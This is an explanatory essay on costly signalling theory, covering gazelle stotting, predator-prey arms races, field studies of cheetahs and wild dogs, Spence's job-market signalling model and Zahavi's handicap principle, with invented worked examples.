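# Costly signalling theory, from stotting gazelles to artificial agents

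## Why a predator should believe its prey

When African wild dogs approach a herd of Thomson's gazelles, some of the gazelles leap repeatedly with all four feet off the ground and their legs held stiff, even though they could be running. Biologists call this stotting, and the leading explanation is that a gazelle stots to show the dogs that a chase would fail. But a gazelle that the dogs could easily catch has even more reason to discourage them. Costly signalling theory, which developed in economics and biology from the 1970s on, tries to explain why a receiver can trust a signal from a sender who would gain by deceiving it. Its best-known answer, which gives the theory its name, is that a signal is trustworthy because it is costly to send. Researchers still argue about whether this is right.

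### Signals, cues and honesty

Biologists use "signal" more narrowly than most people do. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* adopts a definition from Scott-Phillips, who had modified one by Maynard Smith and Harper. An act or structure is a signal if it affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response also evolved. A push that makes another animal move is therefore not a signal. Stotting is a signal only if gazelles evolved to leap because of how predators respond, and predators evolved to respond to the leaping. People can choose their signals, so for them "chosen" can replace "evolved" in the definition.

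A cue also informs others, but it did not evolve to do so. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) gives the example of a mouse whose rustling in the grass reveals its location to a nearby owl, to the mouse's detriment. A gazelle's limp would also be a cue.

"Honest" here means reliable, whatever the sender's intentions. In Hurd's definition, the sender is in a state that the receiver cannot observe but would benefit from knowing, and the signal lets the receiver choose a response that suits that state. The signal only has to be right on average. A signal is deceptive if it draws a response that benefits the sender but would have been good for the receiver only if the sender's state had been different. A slow gazelle whose leap sends the dogs elsewhere has deceived them in this sense, whether or not it intends to. Likewise, saying that a predator believes a signal means only that it acts on it.

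### An arms race with one shared interest

Predators and prey seem at first to have no reason to communicate. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation on one side, such as greater speed in the predator, changes the selection pressure on the other, which may then evolve a counter-adaptation, leading to runaway escalation. They also suggested that prey might have an advantage. Prey that lose a chase die, while a predator that loses one only misses a meal, so selection should act more strongly on the prey. They called this the life-dinner principle.

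McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put that argument into equations and found that the edge disappears easily. In their first model a prey animal dies at a background rate μ_x plus the rate at which predators kill it, which is a·p·N_y/N_x. Here a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, p is the share of attacks that end in a kill, and N_y/N_x is the number of predators per prey animal. A predator dies at a background rate μ_y plus b/(a·p), where b measures how readily failed hunts starve it. The modellers then asked how much a small change in p would lengthen each side's life, relative to its present length. Selection turns out to be stronger on the prey only when

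b < (a·p)² × (N_y/N_x) × (μ_y/μ_x)

Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, which makes the right-hand side small. Going from ten prey per predator to a hundred cuts the threshold tenfold. A gazelle that seldom meets a predator is under only weak pressure to get better at escaping, which biologists call the rare-enemy principle.

The second model, in which both species evolve running speed, has the more useful result for signalling. The share of attacks that succeed often settles at a stable value between 0 and 100%, even while both species keep getting faster. If these races tend to go this way, some chases will always fail, and predators can always gain from knowing beforehand which ones. McLean and colleagues assumed that predators cannot perceive their prey's traits before attacking. A signal like stotting matters because it would let them do so.

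Most attacks in nature fail, although predators are typically larger and faster than their prey, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Bigger, faster, but still outfoxed* (2026), which describes a study that attributes the prey's success to reaction times. In *Energy cost and return for hunting in African wild dogs and cheetahs*, Hubel, Myatt and colleagues (2016) fitted motion-sensing collars to a whole pack of six wild dogs in northern Botswana and recorded 1,119 high-speed chases. An individual dog's chase ended in a kill 15.5% of the time, compared with 26% for cheetahs under the same criteria.

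A failed chase leaves the predator with nothing for its effort. The gazelle has also spent energy, lost feeding time and run some risk of dying. Avoiding such a chase is the one interest they share, and it gives the predator a reason to attend to pursuit-deterrent signals, by which prey show that an attack is likely to fail. However, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 14 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, predators should heed these signals only if both sides are likely to benefit and something guarantees honesty.

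### A herd with invented numbers

An invented example with round numbers shows the conflict precisely. A predator meets gazelles one at a time and decides whether to chase each one. Half the gazelles are fast, and the predator catches them in 10% of chases. The other half are slow, and it catches them in 60%. The predator gains 10 from a meal and loses 3 on every chase, whether or not it succeeds. A gazelle's life is worth 1 to the gazelle.

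| Gazelle | Chance that a chase ends in a kill | Value of a chase to the predator | What the gazelle gains if the predator does not chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 0.10 × 10 − 3 = −2 | 0.10 of a life |
| Slow | 0.60 | 0.60 × 10 − 3 = +3 | 0.60 of a life |
| Picked at random | 0.35 | 0.35 × 10 − 3 = +0.5 | 0.35 of a life |

A predator that cannot tell the two types apart should chase every gazelle, because the average chase still returns 0.5, even though half the chases lose 2 each. With reliable information, it would chase only the slow half and average 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 per gazelle met, three times as much.

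Fast gazelles would also gain if the predator knew which gazelles were fast, since each would avoid a one-in-ten chance of death at every meeting. Slow gazelles would be no worse off, because an uninformed predator chases them anyway, though this ignores the possibility that a predator with energy to spare would hunt more often. The predator therefore shares an interest with the fast half of the herd, but it still wants to chase the slow gazelles, which want to avoid being chased.

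The result in this example depends heavily on the chase cost of 3, which measured energy use alone would not support. Hubel and colleagues estimated that a wild dog uses about 0.30 megajoules in a typical hunt, including both search and chase, and gets up to 21 megajoules of food from a kill. On a scale where the meal is worth 10, the energy used is about 0.14. Even a chase after a fast gazelle would then gain the predator 0.86 on average, so it would have no reason to pass one up.

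Their dogs hunted in woodland, where the median chase covered only 324 metres. Observers on open plains have described much longer pursuits, so chases there may use more energy. A chase can also lead to injury, and McLean and colleagues cite a model by Humphreys and Ruxton in which predators call off attacks to avoid it. A predator that commits to a fast gazelle in a herd also gives up its chance at a slower one nearby, which may well be its largest loss. The 3 in the example has to include the energy, the risk of injury and the lost opportunity.

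### How a free signal collapses

Suppose now that leaping costs a gazelle nothing. In the most favourable starting case, every fast gazelle stots, no slow one does, and predators chase only those that don't stot.

This arrangement will last only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no sender or receiver could do better by changing its behaviour while all the others keep to theirs. In evolutionary terms, no rare new variant can spread. An equilibrium is called separating if different types of sender signal differently, so that the signal informs the receiver, and pooling if all types behave alike and the receiver learns nothing. This arrangement separates the fast from the slow, but it is not an equilibrium.

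To see why, suppose one slow gazelle leaps. Without the leap, the predator would have chased it and killed it with probability 0.6. Because it leaps, the predator goes away. Leaping raises its chance of survival by 0.6 at no cost, so leaping will spread among slow gazelles. A fast gazelle's chance of survival rises by only 0.1. Slow gazelles therefore gain the most from leaping, but once they leap too, the predator can no longer use leaping to identify the fast ones.

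For a while the predators have no reason to change. Most leapers are still fast, and chasing leapers is still a losing business. If a fraction x of the slow gazelles leap, the average chase after a leaper returns

(3x − 2) / (1 + x)

which is negative as long as x is below two thirds. Beyond that point a predator that chases leapers along with all the others does better than one that spares them, and sparing leapers dies out. Meanwhile any predator that still respects the leap goes on rewarding slow gazelles for it, so the rest of the slow take it up. Once they all leap, x equals 1 and the formula gives 0.5, which is what the predator earned with no signal at all. Every gazelle leaps, the leap carries no information, and the predator chases regardless.

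The leap itself then disappears. So far we have assumed that leaping does a gazelle no harm, but real leaping takes at least some energy and delays flight. Even if this lowers a gazelle's chance of survival by only one in a thousand, gazelles that don't leap survive slightly more often, because predators now ignore the leap. Over the generations, the herd stops stotting. In this final state, a pooling equilibrium, a lone gazelle that started leaping again would lower its chance of survival and get no response from predators.

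The collapse leaves predators worse off by 1 per meeting and fast gazelles worse off by 0.1 of a life. Slow gazelles gain nothing lasting from bluffing, because predators chase them again as they did at the start. No gazelle can prevent the collapse by holding back, because a slow gazelle that doesn't leap while predators still trust the leap gets caught more often.

Hurd traces how biologists came to reason this way. The classical ethologists, who founded the study of animal behaviour, mostly thought that displays broadcast the sender's inner state, to the benefit of both sides. In the 1970s biologists began to analyse selection at the level of the gene and to borrow from game theory, and they could no longer assume that both sides benefited. If every fighting animal signals enormous strength and every chick signals starvation, receivers should evolve to ignore these signals. Krebs and Dawkins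 went further and treated signals between animals with conflicting interests as attempts at manipulation, to which receivers develop growing "sales resistance", making communication a second arms race alongside the one over speed.

Some evidence supported the pessimists. Threats between rivals resemble bids in an auction. An animal that reveals how far it will go invites its opponent to go slightly further, so honest threats should not last. According to Hurd, Peter Caryl reviewed data on the threat displays of birds in 1979 and found that hardly any display led to an attack more than half the time. Critics later pointed out that the displays do predict escalation, but only weakly. Receivers apparently get some information from them, though much less than the classical picture implied.

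Signalling may also break down in a less orderly way than the arithmetic above implies. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* describes computer simulations of populations that contained only predators and harmless prey, with no toxic species for the prey to mimic. The prey kept evolving towards whatever signal the predators avoided at the time, and the predators kept changing which signals they avoided. No lasting convention formed, and the predators apparently had the advantage. This is the same failure as in the gazelle example, except that the signals keep changing.

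All of this depends on the sender and receiver having conflicting interests. A cost-free signal can persist when they agree closely enough about what the receiver should do.

### How a cue becomes a signal

It is also hard to see how stotting could have begun if no gazelle stotted and no predator responded to it. As Tomasik (2014) explains in *How Do Signals Evolve?*, the first gazelle to stot in front of a cheetah that attaches no meaning to it only slows itself down.

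Tomasik guesses that fitter gazelles were a little jumpier to begin with, for reasons unconnected with predators' decisions. In the invented herd, a predator that happened to pass over the bouncier animals would do better than one that chased everything, up to the full 1.5 if bounce tracked speed perfectly. At this stage the bounce is only a cue. Once predators use it, a gazelle that bounces slightly more than it otherwise would is a less likely target, so selection starts to favour bouncing for its effect on predators, and the bounce becomes a signal. This speculation fits what biologists think about signals in general. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, presume that most signals began as traits that already reflected quality, and note that the process is sometimes called ritualization.

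Simulations support this route and suggest another. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, communication emerged only from an action that senders already performed or a reaction that receivers already had. Systems that started from a reaction were more likely to collapse because the signals became unreliable, as one would expect if senders can exploit an existing response. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* describes the first route in detail. Simulated agents varied in when they returned to the nest and how long they stayed, and these differences happened to carry information about where food was. Other agents evolved to respond, and selection then turned the timing into a full signal. This signal evolved faster than one based on amplitude, for which the sending and the response had to evolve together.

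A cue can therefore start a signal, but it does not keep the signal honest. Once predators pass over the gazelles that bounce more, slow gazelles gain by bouncing too, and they gain six times as much as fast ones. Yet gazelles do stot, and presumably have for a very long time. If predators take any notice, something must be stopping slow gazelles from leaping as well as fast ones.

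## Field studies of stotting since the 1960s

Why slow gazelles don't bluff is a puzzle only if gazelles stot at predators and slow ones stot less, and neither is obvious from watching a herd. Zoologists have studied the behaviour of wild Thomson's gazelles since the 1960s, when Fritz Walther published observations from the Ngorongoro Crater in Tanzania, but the main attempts to find out why they stot came in the 1980s.

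Springbok, impala, mule deer and pronghorn stot as well as Thomson's gazelles, and so do lambs and young goats. In southern Africa people call stotting "pronking", from an Afrikaans verb for showing off. Animals may stot before they start to run and again during the run, but Thomson's gazelles do not stot when a predator is within about 40 metres.

### The rival explanations

Stotting makes a gazelle more visible and takes time it could spend running, so it presumably has a compensating benefit. Explanations differ mainly over who, if anyone, is meant to respond to the leap, and they lead to different predictions about when gazelles should stot.

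| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Leaping is a fast way to escape or to clear obstacles | Most stotting when the predator is close |
| It lets a gazelle see over grass | More stotting in tall vegetation, less once the predator is in plain view |
| It warns the herd | Stotting only in company, above all near relatives |
| It startles or confuses the predator | Fewer kills when many gazelles stot at once |
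| It is play | Mostly young animals, often with no predator about |
| It shows a mother that something has disturbed her fawn | Stotting only by the young |
| It attracts mates | Mostly one sex, with potential mates nearby |
| It shows a predator that the gazelle has noticed it ("I have seen you") | Mostly at stalkers, by gazelles in any condition |
| It shows a predator that the gazelle would win a chase ("I can outrun you") | Mostly at coursers, and more by gazelles in good condition |

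Several of these explanations fit Thomson's gazelles badly. Gazelles stop leaping when a predator gets close, which they would not do if leaping were a fast way to escape. Seeing over grass may matter to animals that live in tall vegetation, but gazelles also stot at wild dogs that approach in full view. Young gazelles may sometimes leap in play or to get their mother's attention, but adults stot too, usually at predators. On his blog Why Evolution Is True, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne rules out courtship because both sexes stot and they do so outside any sexual context.

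The idea that stotting warns the herd is harder to rule out. Such an alarm would put the gazelle at a disadvantage while helping its neighbours, so Coyne points out that it would probably evolve only if the neighbours were close relatives. It also seems odd that a gazelle would keep giving the alarm once the whole herd is running.

Some evidence supports the idea that stotting confuses predators. According to Coyne, wild dogs were less likely to make a kill when more of the gazelles in the group stotted. He doesn't believe the explanation, because predators could learn to concentrate on the leaping animals, which might be easier to catch. There is also a simpler explanation for the dogs' lower success. If gazelles in good condition stot more, a group with many stotting gazelles has many fast ones, and dogs would do badly against it whether or not they were confused.

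That leaves the two explanations in which the predator learns something useful. They concern different facts about the gazelle, and only "I can outrun you" requires slow gazelles not to leap. They are easy to confuse because in both, the predator would give up and the gazelle would benefit.

### What cheetahs did

Tim Caro, a biologist who studied cheetahs and gazelles in the Serengeti, published two papers on stotting in 1986, one reviewing the explanations for it and the other testing their predictions. At least eleven explanations had been proposed by then, according to Science Frontiers' *How The Cheetah Lost Its Stotts* (1986), which summarised a report in *New Scientist*. Caro had seen Thomson's gazelles stot more than 200 times, usually in response to a cheetah or to Caro himself.

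Cheetahs often gave up after a gazelle stotted. When they chased a stotting gazelle, they were much less likely to make a kill, and nobody had yet seen a predator catch one. Caro concluded that adult gazelles stot to show a cheetah that it has lost the advantage of surprise. He thought the evidence was too weak to support or refute several alternatives, including the idea that gazelles stot to advertise their health.

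The absence of kills could easily be luck unless a good number of the 200 occasions when a gazelle stotted involved a chase. On some of them the only "predator" was a biologist, and on many others the cheetah gave up. Hubel and colleagues later found that cheetahs in Botswana caught 26% of what they chased. At that rate, if stotting made no difference, five chases in a row would all fail about 22% of the time, and ten would all fail about 5% of the time.

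It is also unclear how much the stotting itself contributed to the cheetahs giving up. A gazelle that stots at a cheetah has noticed it, and a cheetah might abandon any gazelle that has noticed it, whether the gazelle leaps, stares or runs. Gazelles also don't stot at very close range, so the ones that do stot will tend to have a longer start. To separate these effects, an observer would have to compare stotting and non-stotting gazelles that noticed a cheetah at the same distance.

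If Caro is right about cheetahs, though, the problem of bluffing mostly goes away. In the invented herd, the 60% would now apply to gazelles that have not noticed the cheetah and the 10% to those that have, so a chase would again be worth +3 to the predator in the first case and −2 in the second. A slow gazelle that had noticed the cheetah would be signalling honestly when it leapt, even if the leap showed nothing about its speed or strength, and the cheetah would do best to leave. A gazelle that had noticed nothing could bluff only by leaping at every patch of grass that might hide a cheetah, which would take far more time than looking.

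### What wild dogs did

FitzGibbon (1994) explains in *The costs and benefits of predator inspection behaviour in Thomson's gazelles* that stalkers such as cheetahs and lions rely on surprise and a short, very fast chase, while coursers such as wild dogs and spotted hyenas approach in full view and rely more on stamina. Gazelles therefore have much less reason to show wild dogs that they have been seen. If stotting served only this purpose, gazelles should stot mainly at cheetahs.

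FitzGibbon and Fanshawe reported in 1988 that Thomson's gazelles were far more likely to stot at coursers such as wild dogs than at stalkers such as cheetahs. The gazelles that wild dogs selected stotted at lower rates than the ones they passed over. Among the gazelles the dogs chased, those that escaped were more likely to have stotted than those that were killed, and they stotted for longer. Gazelles were less likely to stot at wild dogs in the dry season, when they were probably in poor condition, than in the wet season, and those that did stot did so at lower rates.

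FitzGibbon and Fanshawe suggested that stotting could be an honest signal of a gazelle's ability to outrun predators, and that coursers take it into account when choosing prey. Together, the findings support most of that explanation. The seasonal difference suggests that stotting varies with condition, the escapes suggest that it predicts the outcome of a chase, and the dogs' choices suggest that they respond to stotting.

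The seasonal difference is the hardest finding to explain if stotting means "I have seen you". A hungry gazelle can presumably see a pack of dogs about as well as a well-fed one can, so it has just as much reason to show that it has noticed them. But the gazelles' poor condition was inferred from the time of year, and the seasons also differ in grass height and ground firmness, either of which might affect leaping.

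FitzGibbon's 1994 paper indirectly strengthens the case by describing another way gazelles can show a predator that they have noticed it. Gazelles often walk towards a predator and follow it, for 14 minutes on average and sometimes for as long as 72. FitzGibbon observed this in the Serengeti between March 1985 and April 1987, and counted how many of the groups that detected each kind of predator approached it.

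| Predator | How it hunts | Groups observed | Groups that approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Stalker | 173 | 52% |
| Lion | Stalker | 52 | 39% |
| Wild dog | Courser | 176 | 3% |
| Spotted hyena | Courser | 38 | 0% |

Gazelles seem to approach predators for several reasons. They can watch the predator, and younger gazelles can learn about it. They may also be driving cheetahs out of the area, since cheetahs moved further between rests and between hunting attempts when gazelles followed them. FitzGibbon estimated that an adult gazelle died in one of every 5,000 approaches to a cheetah, and a half-grown or adolescent gazelle in one of every 417. Gazelles evidently accept this risk with stalkers such as cheetahs, but they almost never approach coursers such as wild dogs. They stot more at coursers than at stalkers, so they are unlikely to stot at wild dogs chiefly to show that they have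 seen them.

In the encounters that FitzGibbon recorded, gazelles had enough space to stot at cheetahs. The nearest that a cheetah came to a group before any gazelle approached it averaged 193 metres, well outside the range at which gazelles stop stotting. In some hunts, though, gazelles will have fewer opportunities to stot because they notice the cheetah only when it is already close.

Caro mostly saw gazelles stot at cheetahs, for which surprise matters, and concluded that gazelles stot to signal that they have seen the predator. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe based their case on hunts by wild dogs, which depend on stamina, and concluded that gazelles stot to signal their condition. Both conclusions may be right, since a gazelle could use the same leap to discourage either predator.

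### What the correlations leave open

On Why Evolution Is True, Coyne calls FitzGibbon and Fanshawe's data scanty and the results "barely significant", though he allows that this kind of fieldwork is very hard. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Coyne finds "I have seen you" the most credible explanation for stotting, but he doesn't think any of the explanations is highly convincing.

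A larger sample would resolve that complaint, but it would not show whether the dogs respond to stotting at all. For example, suppose that 80% of the fast gazelles and 20% of the slow ones in the invented herd stot, but the dogs ignore stotting. They choose targets by another cue, such as a stiff gait or a slow start, and chase a slow gazelle four times out of five. As before, they catch 10% of the fast gazelles they chase and 60% of the slow ones.

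| Group of gazelles | Share that stot |
|---|---|
| The whole herd | 50% |
| Those the dogs chase | 32% |
| Those the dogs chase and kill | 22% |
| Those that escape a chase | 42% |

If fast gazelles stot more and wild dogs have some other way of telling which gazelles are slow, the dogs will chase gazelles that stot less than the herd as a whole, and the gazelles that escape will stot more than the ones that die. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe found both patterns, so their results could arise even if dogs ignored stotting.

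Wild dogs probably have other ways to judge a gazelle's condition. They seem to take slow animals, including the old, the sick, the injured and males in poor condition, more often than stalking predators do. A dog that can spot a limp or a lagging runner may not need to count leaps. If dogs ignore stotting, it might still carry information, but it would be at most a cue.

In this example, an observer would have to record about 90 gazelles that died and about 90 that escaped to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 22% and 42% at the 5% level. Wild dogs were the rarest of the four predators that FitzGibbon watched in the Serengeti. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe got more information from each hunt by measuring the rate and duration of stotting as well as its presence, but one would still expect marginal results from a real effect of this size in a small sample.

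Gazelles in a group may also copy each other, which would make the effective sample smaller than the number of animals observed. In FitzGibbon's study of gazelles approaching cheetahs, the whole group approached in 36% of cases and no gazelle did in 45%, so only about a fifth of the groups split. She therefore analysed groups rather than individuals. If stotting spreads through a herd in the same way, twenty gazelles in one hunt provide much less evidence than one gazelle in each of twenty hunts.

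The gazelles that escaped could have stotted longer because they were already escaping. A gazelle with a comfortable lead has time to leap, but it has to stop leaping and run as the dogs close in. Gazelles that were caught would therefore have spent less of the chase stotting, even if all the gazelles were equally inclined to stot at the start. Counting only the leaps made before the dogs chose a target would avoid this problem.

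Lotem, Wagner and Balshine-Earn, in *The overlooked signaling component of nonsignaling behavior*, argue that the best and perhaps only way to test whether a behaviour works as a signal is to change the behaviour itself and see whether other animals respond. Giving some animals extra food, or hampering them physically, could show whether the behaviour depends on their quality, but not whether other animals use it as a source of information.

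Researchers have tested ornaments by altering them, for example by lengthening the tails of male birds and recording how females react. Behaviour is much harder to alter without changing the rest of the animal. Weights on a gazelle's legs would reduce its stotting, but they would also slow its running, and a dog that then chose it might be responding to either change. Nobody appears to have solved this problem for stotting, although researchers have experimented with the signals of other prey.

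### What a failed chase costs the predator

Stotting can deter a predator only if the predator loses something in a failed chase. Hubel and colleagues put collars on wild dogs in Botswana and found that a hunt uses little energy, and the chase accounts for only part of it.

Their estimate of 0.30 megajoules for a typical hunt combines about 0.16 for the search and 0.14 for the chase. The dog walks or trots about 1,546 metres, using 107 joules per metre, and then chases for 324 metres at an assumed four times that rate. By the time it sees a gazelle, it has already used the search energy, so giving up the chase would save only the 0.14 megajoules. Because a kill could provide 21 megajoules, a chase is worth the energy if it succeeds more than about once in 150 attempts. The same calculation for cheetahs, which chased for a median of only 139 metres, gives about once in 500.

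Even counting failed hunts, a solitary dog would get about 11 times as much energy from a kill as it spent hunting for it, and a solitary cheetah about 22 times as much.

The Serengeti may differ from the Botswana woodland in ways that matter. In the woodland, the dogs flushed prey and made many short dashes, often chasing different animals at the same time. Impala make up more than 80% of the wild dogs' catch there, and Hubel and colleagues assumed a 40-kilogram carcass. On short-grass plains like those of the Serengeti, observers have described dogs running down a single animal over many kilometres.

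The same figures give the chase length at which energy would start to matter. For a gazelle that the dogs catch 10% of the time, the expected meal is 2.1 megajoules per dog, which a dog would use up in nearly five kilometres at the high-speed rate. If six dogs hunt together and share a 20-kilogram carcass, which is closer to the size of a Thomson's gazelle, the distance falls to about 2.8 kilometres. A steadier run uses less energy per metre, so the true distance could be up to four times as long. Long chases on the plains might therefore use more energy than a fast gazelle is worth, but chases like those in Botswana would not.

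A dog that chases a fast gazelle probably loses much more by missing the chance at a slower one nearby than by using energy on the chase. By the same figures, a dog that picks a gazelle it catches 10% of the time instead of one it catches 60% of the time gives up half a meal on average, or 10.5 megajoules, which is about 75 times what the chase uses. Hubel and colleagues suggest that the hours suitable for hunting limit wild dogs more than energy does. At about 23 minutes from one chase to the next, a three-hour morning has room for only about eight chases.

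This means that a stotting gazelle in a herd would only have to convince the dogs that another gazelle is easier to catch, not that a chase is a waste of effort. The dogs would still hunt, but they would kill a slower neighbour. That fits FitzGibbon and Fanshawe's observation that wild dogs selected the gazelles that stotted less. It also gives slow gazelles a stronger motive to stot, since those that don't become the targets. A lone gazelle has no neighbour to divert the dogs to, so on the Botswana figures its stotting should do little to deter them. Records of how wild dogs respond to lone stotting gazelles would help test this.

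The collars recorded only what the predators did, so Hubel and colleagues had no direct information on which species each dog was chasing or whether the prey stotted. Similar collars on gazelles could record their leaps and running speeds, which would show whether the animals that stot more also run faster or for longer. The evidence that stotting signals condition still comes mainly from observations almost forty years old.

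### An index or a handicap

If FitzGibbon and Fanshawe are right that stotting shows condition, something must prevent gazelles in poor condition from stotting just as much. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper thought the natural explanation was that stotting is "an index of condition and of escape capability", used especially towards coursing predators. An index is a signal that is hard to fake because it is physically tied to the quality it shows. On this view, a weak gazelle stots less because its legs and lungs limit how much it can stot.

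They found it "hard to see" how stotting could be a handicap, unless perhaps gazelles direct it at other gazelles. "Handicap" is the biologist Amotz Zahavi's term for a signal that receivers trust because it is costly or wasteful. The contents list at the bookseller TextbookRush puts stotting under "Some problem cases" in the chapter on indices, so they also seem to have regarded it as an awkward example of an index.

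A gazelle could show its speed by running fast instead of stotting. Lotem and colleagues discuss how Maynard Smith and Harper, in earlier work, distinguished the two. Maynard Smith and Harper did not count running faster because a predator is watching as a signal, since nothing about the running evolved specifically to change what the predator does. They counted stotting as a signal because it emphasises running ability, much as a mane emphasises size. The biologist Oren Hasson counted the extra speed as a signal too, because its added cost brings a benefit only through its effect on the predator.

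Stotting is an index only if the ability to leap repeatedly on stiff legs depends on the same muscles, stamina or health that decide a chase. This is plausible, but the closest anyone has come to measuring it is FitzGibbon and Fanshawe's finding that the gazelles that escaped had stotted for longer, which has the problems already described. If leaping and running drew on different abilities, a gazelle could be good at one and poor at the other, and predators would learn little about how well it runs from watching it leap.

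The handicap explanation depends on stotting being costly, but researchers know little about whether it is. Stotting takes time a gazelle could spend escaping, but how much energy it uses is less certain. One reader of Coyne's post on Why Evolution Is True wondered whether the stiff legs act as springs, in which case stotting might use less energy than running. Gazelles also don't stot when a predator is close enough for a moment's delay to be fatal, so they seem to do it when the risk is lowest. This makes stotting look less like deliberate waste, although a delay at 100 metres could still matter in a long chase.

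FitzGibbon and Fanshawe's results are consistent with stotting being either an index or a handicap. Gazelles might stot less in the dry season because they are too weak to keep it up, as with an index. Or they might be able to leap but hold back because the lost time would be too dangerous in their condition, as with a handicap. Observing how well weak gazelles leap when no predator is near and a delay is harmless could help distinguish the two. If they still leap poorly, the limit is physical. If they leap as well as strong gazelles, the risk is holding them back, and what matters is how much a second's delay raises the chance of death for a slow gazelle compared with a fast one.

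## From Spence and Zahavi to Grafen's model, 1973 to 1990

A weak gazelle might be able to stot but still hold back, because delaying its escape puts it in more danger than it would a strong gazelle. Similarly, some people who could finish a degree skip college because it would take them more effort than it would a better student. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how a difference like this can keep a signal honest, two years before Zahavi published his theory of handicaps. Biologists argued about handicaps until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a general model in which they work.

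### Schooling as a signal

Spence, an economist, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Weaker workers are worth 1 to the employer and abler workers 2. Before applying, workers can buy an amount of schooling, y, which the employer can see. It costs a weaker worker y and an abler worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Schooling in this model does not make workers more productive.

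Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least some amount y* is abler and everyone with less is weaker, and pays wages of 2 and 1 accordingly. An applicant gains nothing from schooling that falls short of y* or goes beyond it, so the only sensible choices are 0 and y*. A weaker worker nets 1 without schooling and 2 − y* with it, and will do without if

1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1

An abler worker nets 1 without schooling and 2 − y*/2 with it, and will buy it if

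2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds of worker. At y* = 1.5, schooling would leave a weaker worker with 0.5 and an abler worker with 1.25, while either would have 1 without it. After hiring, the employer finds that the schooled workers are worth 2 and the others 1, as expected, and has no reason to change the wages. Spence called such beliefs self-confirming.

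This works only because schooling costs abler workers less. Both kinds of worker gain 1 from the higher wage, so if schooling cost them both y, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. If employers paid 1 to people without schooling and an average wage to everyone with y*, all applicants would still buy y* as long as it cost them less than the difference in pay. The requirement would then look like a test of ability without separating abler workers from the rest.

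A difference in cost is necessary for honest signalling, but it isn't always sufficient. Spence gave the example of schooling available only in amounts of one or three units. Three units would cost a more able worker 1.5, which is more than the extra wage. One unit would cost a less able worker exactly as much as the extra wage, so it would not reliably deter less able workers from getting the schooling.

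Signalling may also never start. Suppose half the workers are abler and the employer pays 1.5, the average, to anyone without schooling. An abler worker who took 1.5 units of schooling to earn 2 would be left with 1.25 after its cost, and would do better without it. Nobody gets schooling, so the employer never sees what schooled workers are like.

Much of the spending on an honest signal can be wasted. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and costs each abler worker another 0.4. If half the workers are abler, every honest arrangement leaves both groups worse off than if nobody could signal and the employer paid everyone 1.5. The weaker workers get 1, and the abler ones net less than 1.5. But an abler worker who gave up schooling while the others kept it would earn only 1. If abler workers are a minority, signalling can leave them better off. With a quarter of the workers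 abler, the average wage without signalling would be 1.25, and at y* = 1.2 the abler workers net 1.4.

The model does not determine which requirement a market settles on. Spence pointed out that employers could even set different requirements for men and women with identical abilities and costs. If they required 1.1 units of schooling from men and 1.9 from women, schooling would be an honest signal in both groups, but abler women would net 1.05 and abler men 1.45.

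### Zahavi's handicaps

Zahavi approached the problem through ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which makes a male easier for predators to see and may make it harder for him to escape. Darwin thought such ornaments spread because females preferred them, but he could not satisfactorily explain the preference. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that females prefer the tail because it is dangerous. A peacock that has survived despite a long tail has passed a test, so a peahen that chooses him can be more confident of his quality. Darwin had seen the harm to survival as a by-product of sexual selection, but Zahavi thought ornaments worked only because of that harm.

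Suppose half of the peacocks in a population are vigorous, and every male, vigorous or feeble, grows a long tail. If 80% of the vigorous males and 20% of the feeble ones survive, four out of five survivors are vigorous. If the tail killed half of each group, the survivors would still be half vigorous and half feeble, and a peahen would learn nothing about a male's vigour from his tail. For the tail to be a useful signal, it has to kill a larger share of the feeble males than of the vigorous ones. Zahavi more or less assumed this when he wrote that only the best males could sustain the handicap.

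Zahavi thought a harmless marker could not replace a handicap. Even if good males happened to carry the marker, its genetic link to quality could change, and poor males would then carry it too. A handicap needs no such link because it has already weeded out many of the poor males by the time a female chooses.

Getting this information also has drawbacks for females. A peahen would do better with an equally good male without the long tail, if she could identify him, and her sons may inherit the handicap. Zahavi expected a preference for handicaps to evolve only where the benefit of choosing a better mate outweighed these drawbacks.

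Zahavi applied the idea to many other habits that seem wasteful. Warblers sing in the open, although a bird that only wanted to announce its location could do so more safely. Kittiwakes, a kind of gull, fight fiercely for nest sites in the centre of a colony while well-protected sites elsewhere are empty. Zahavi said explicitly that these cases were illustrations, not proof. He also expected a handicap to impose its cost on the same quality that the receiver cares about. Stotting fits that expectation, since a gazelle that leaps gives up some of its head start.

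### The early objections

In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle*, Maynard Smith recalled that Zahavi had been describing the idea at meetings and that he had persuaded Zahavi to publish it so that others could examine it properly. Zahavi distrusted mathematical models and argued entirely in words. In 1976 Maynard Smith published a mathematical model in which the handicap failed, and Davis and O'Donald published another critical model the same year.

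Maynard Smith objected, among other things, that a female that chooses a handicapped male gets his good qualities for her offspring, but her sons also inherit the handicap, which may cancel the benefit. Davis and O'Donald's main objection was that the handicap would have to be very costly.

Maynard Smith later identified a more basic reason why his model had failed. In Web of Stories' *How Alan Grafen proves Zahavi's Handicap principle in sexual selection*, he explained that he had made the handicap equally costly for all males, whatever their quality. He had left out any difference in cost because he didn't think Zahavi had proposed one, and Zahavi could not identify the assumption that needed changing.

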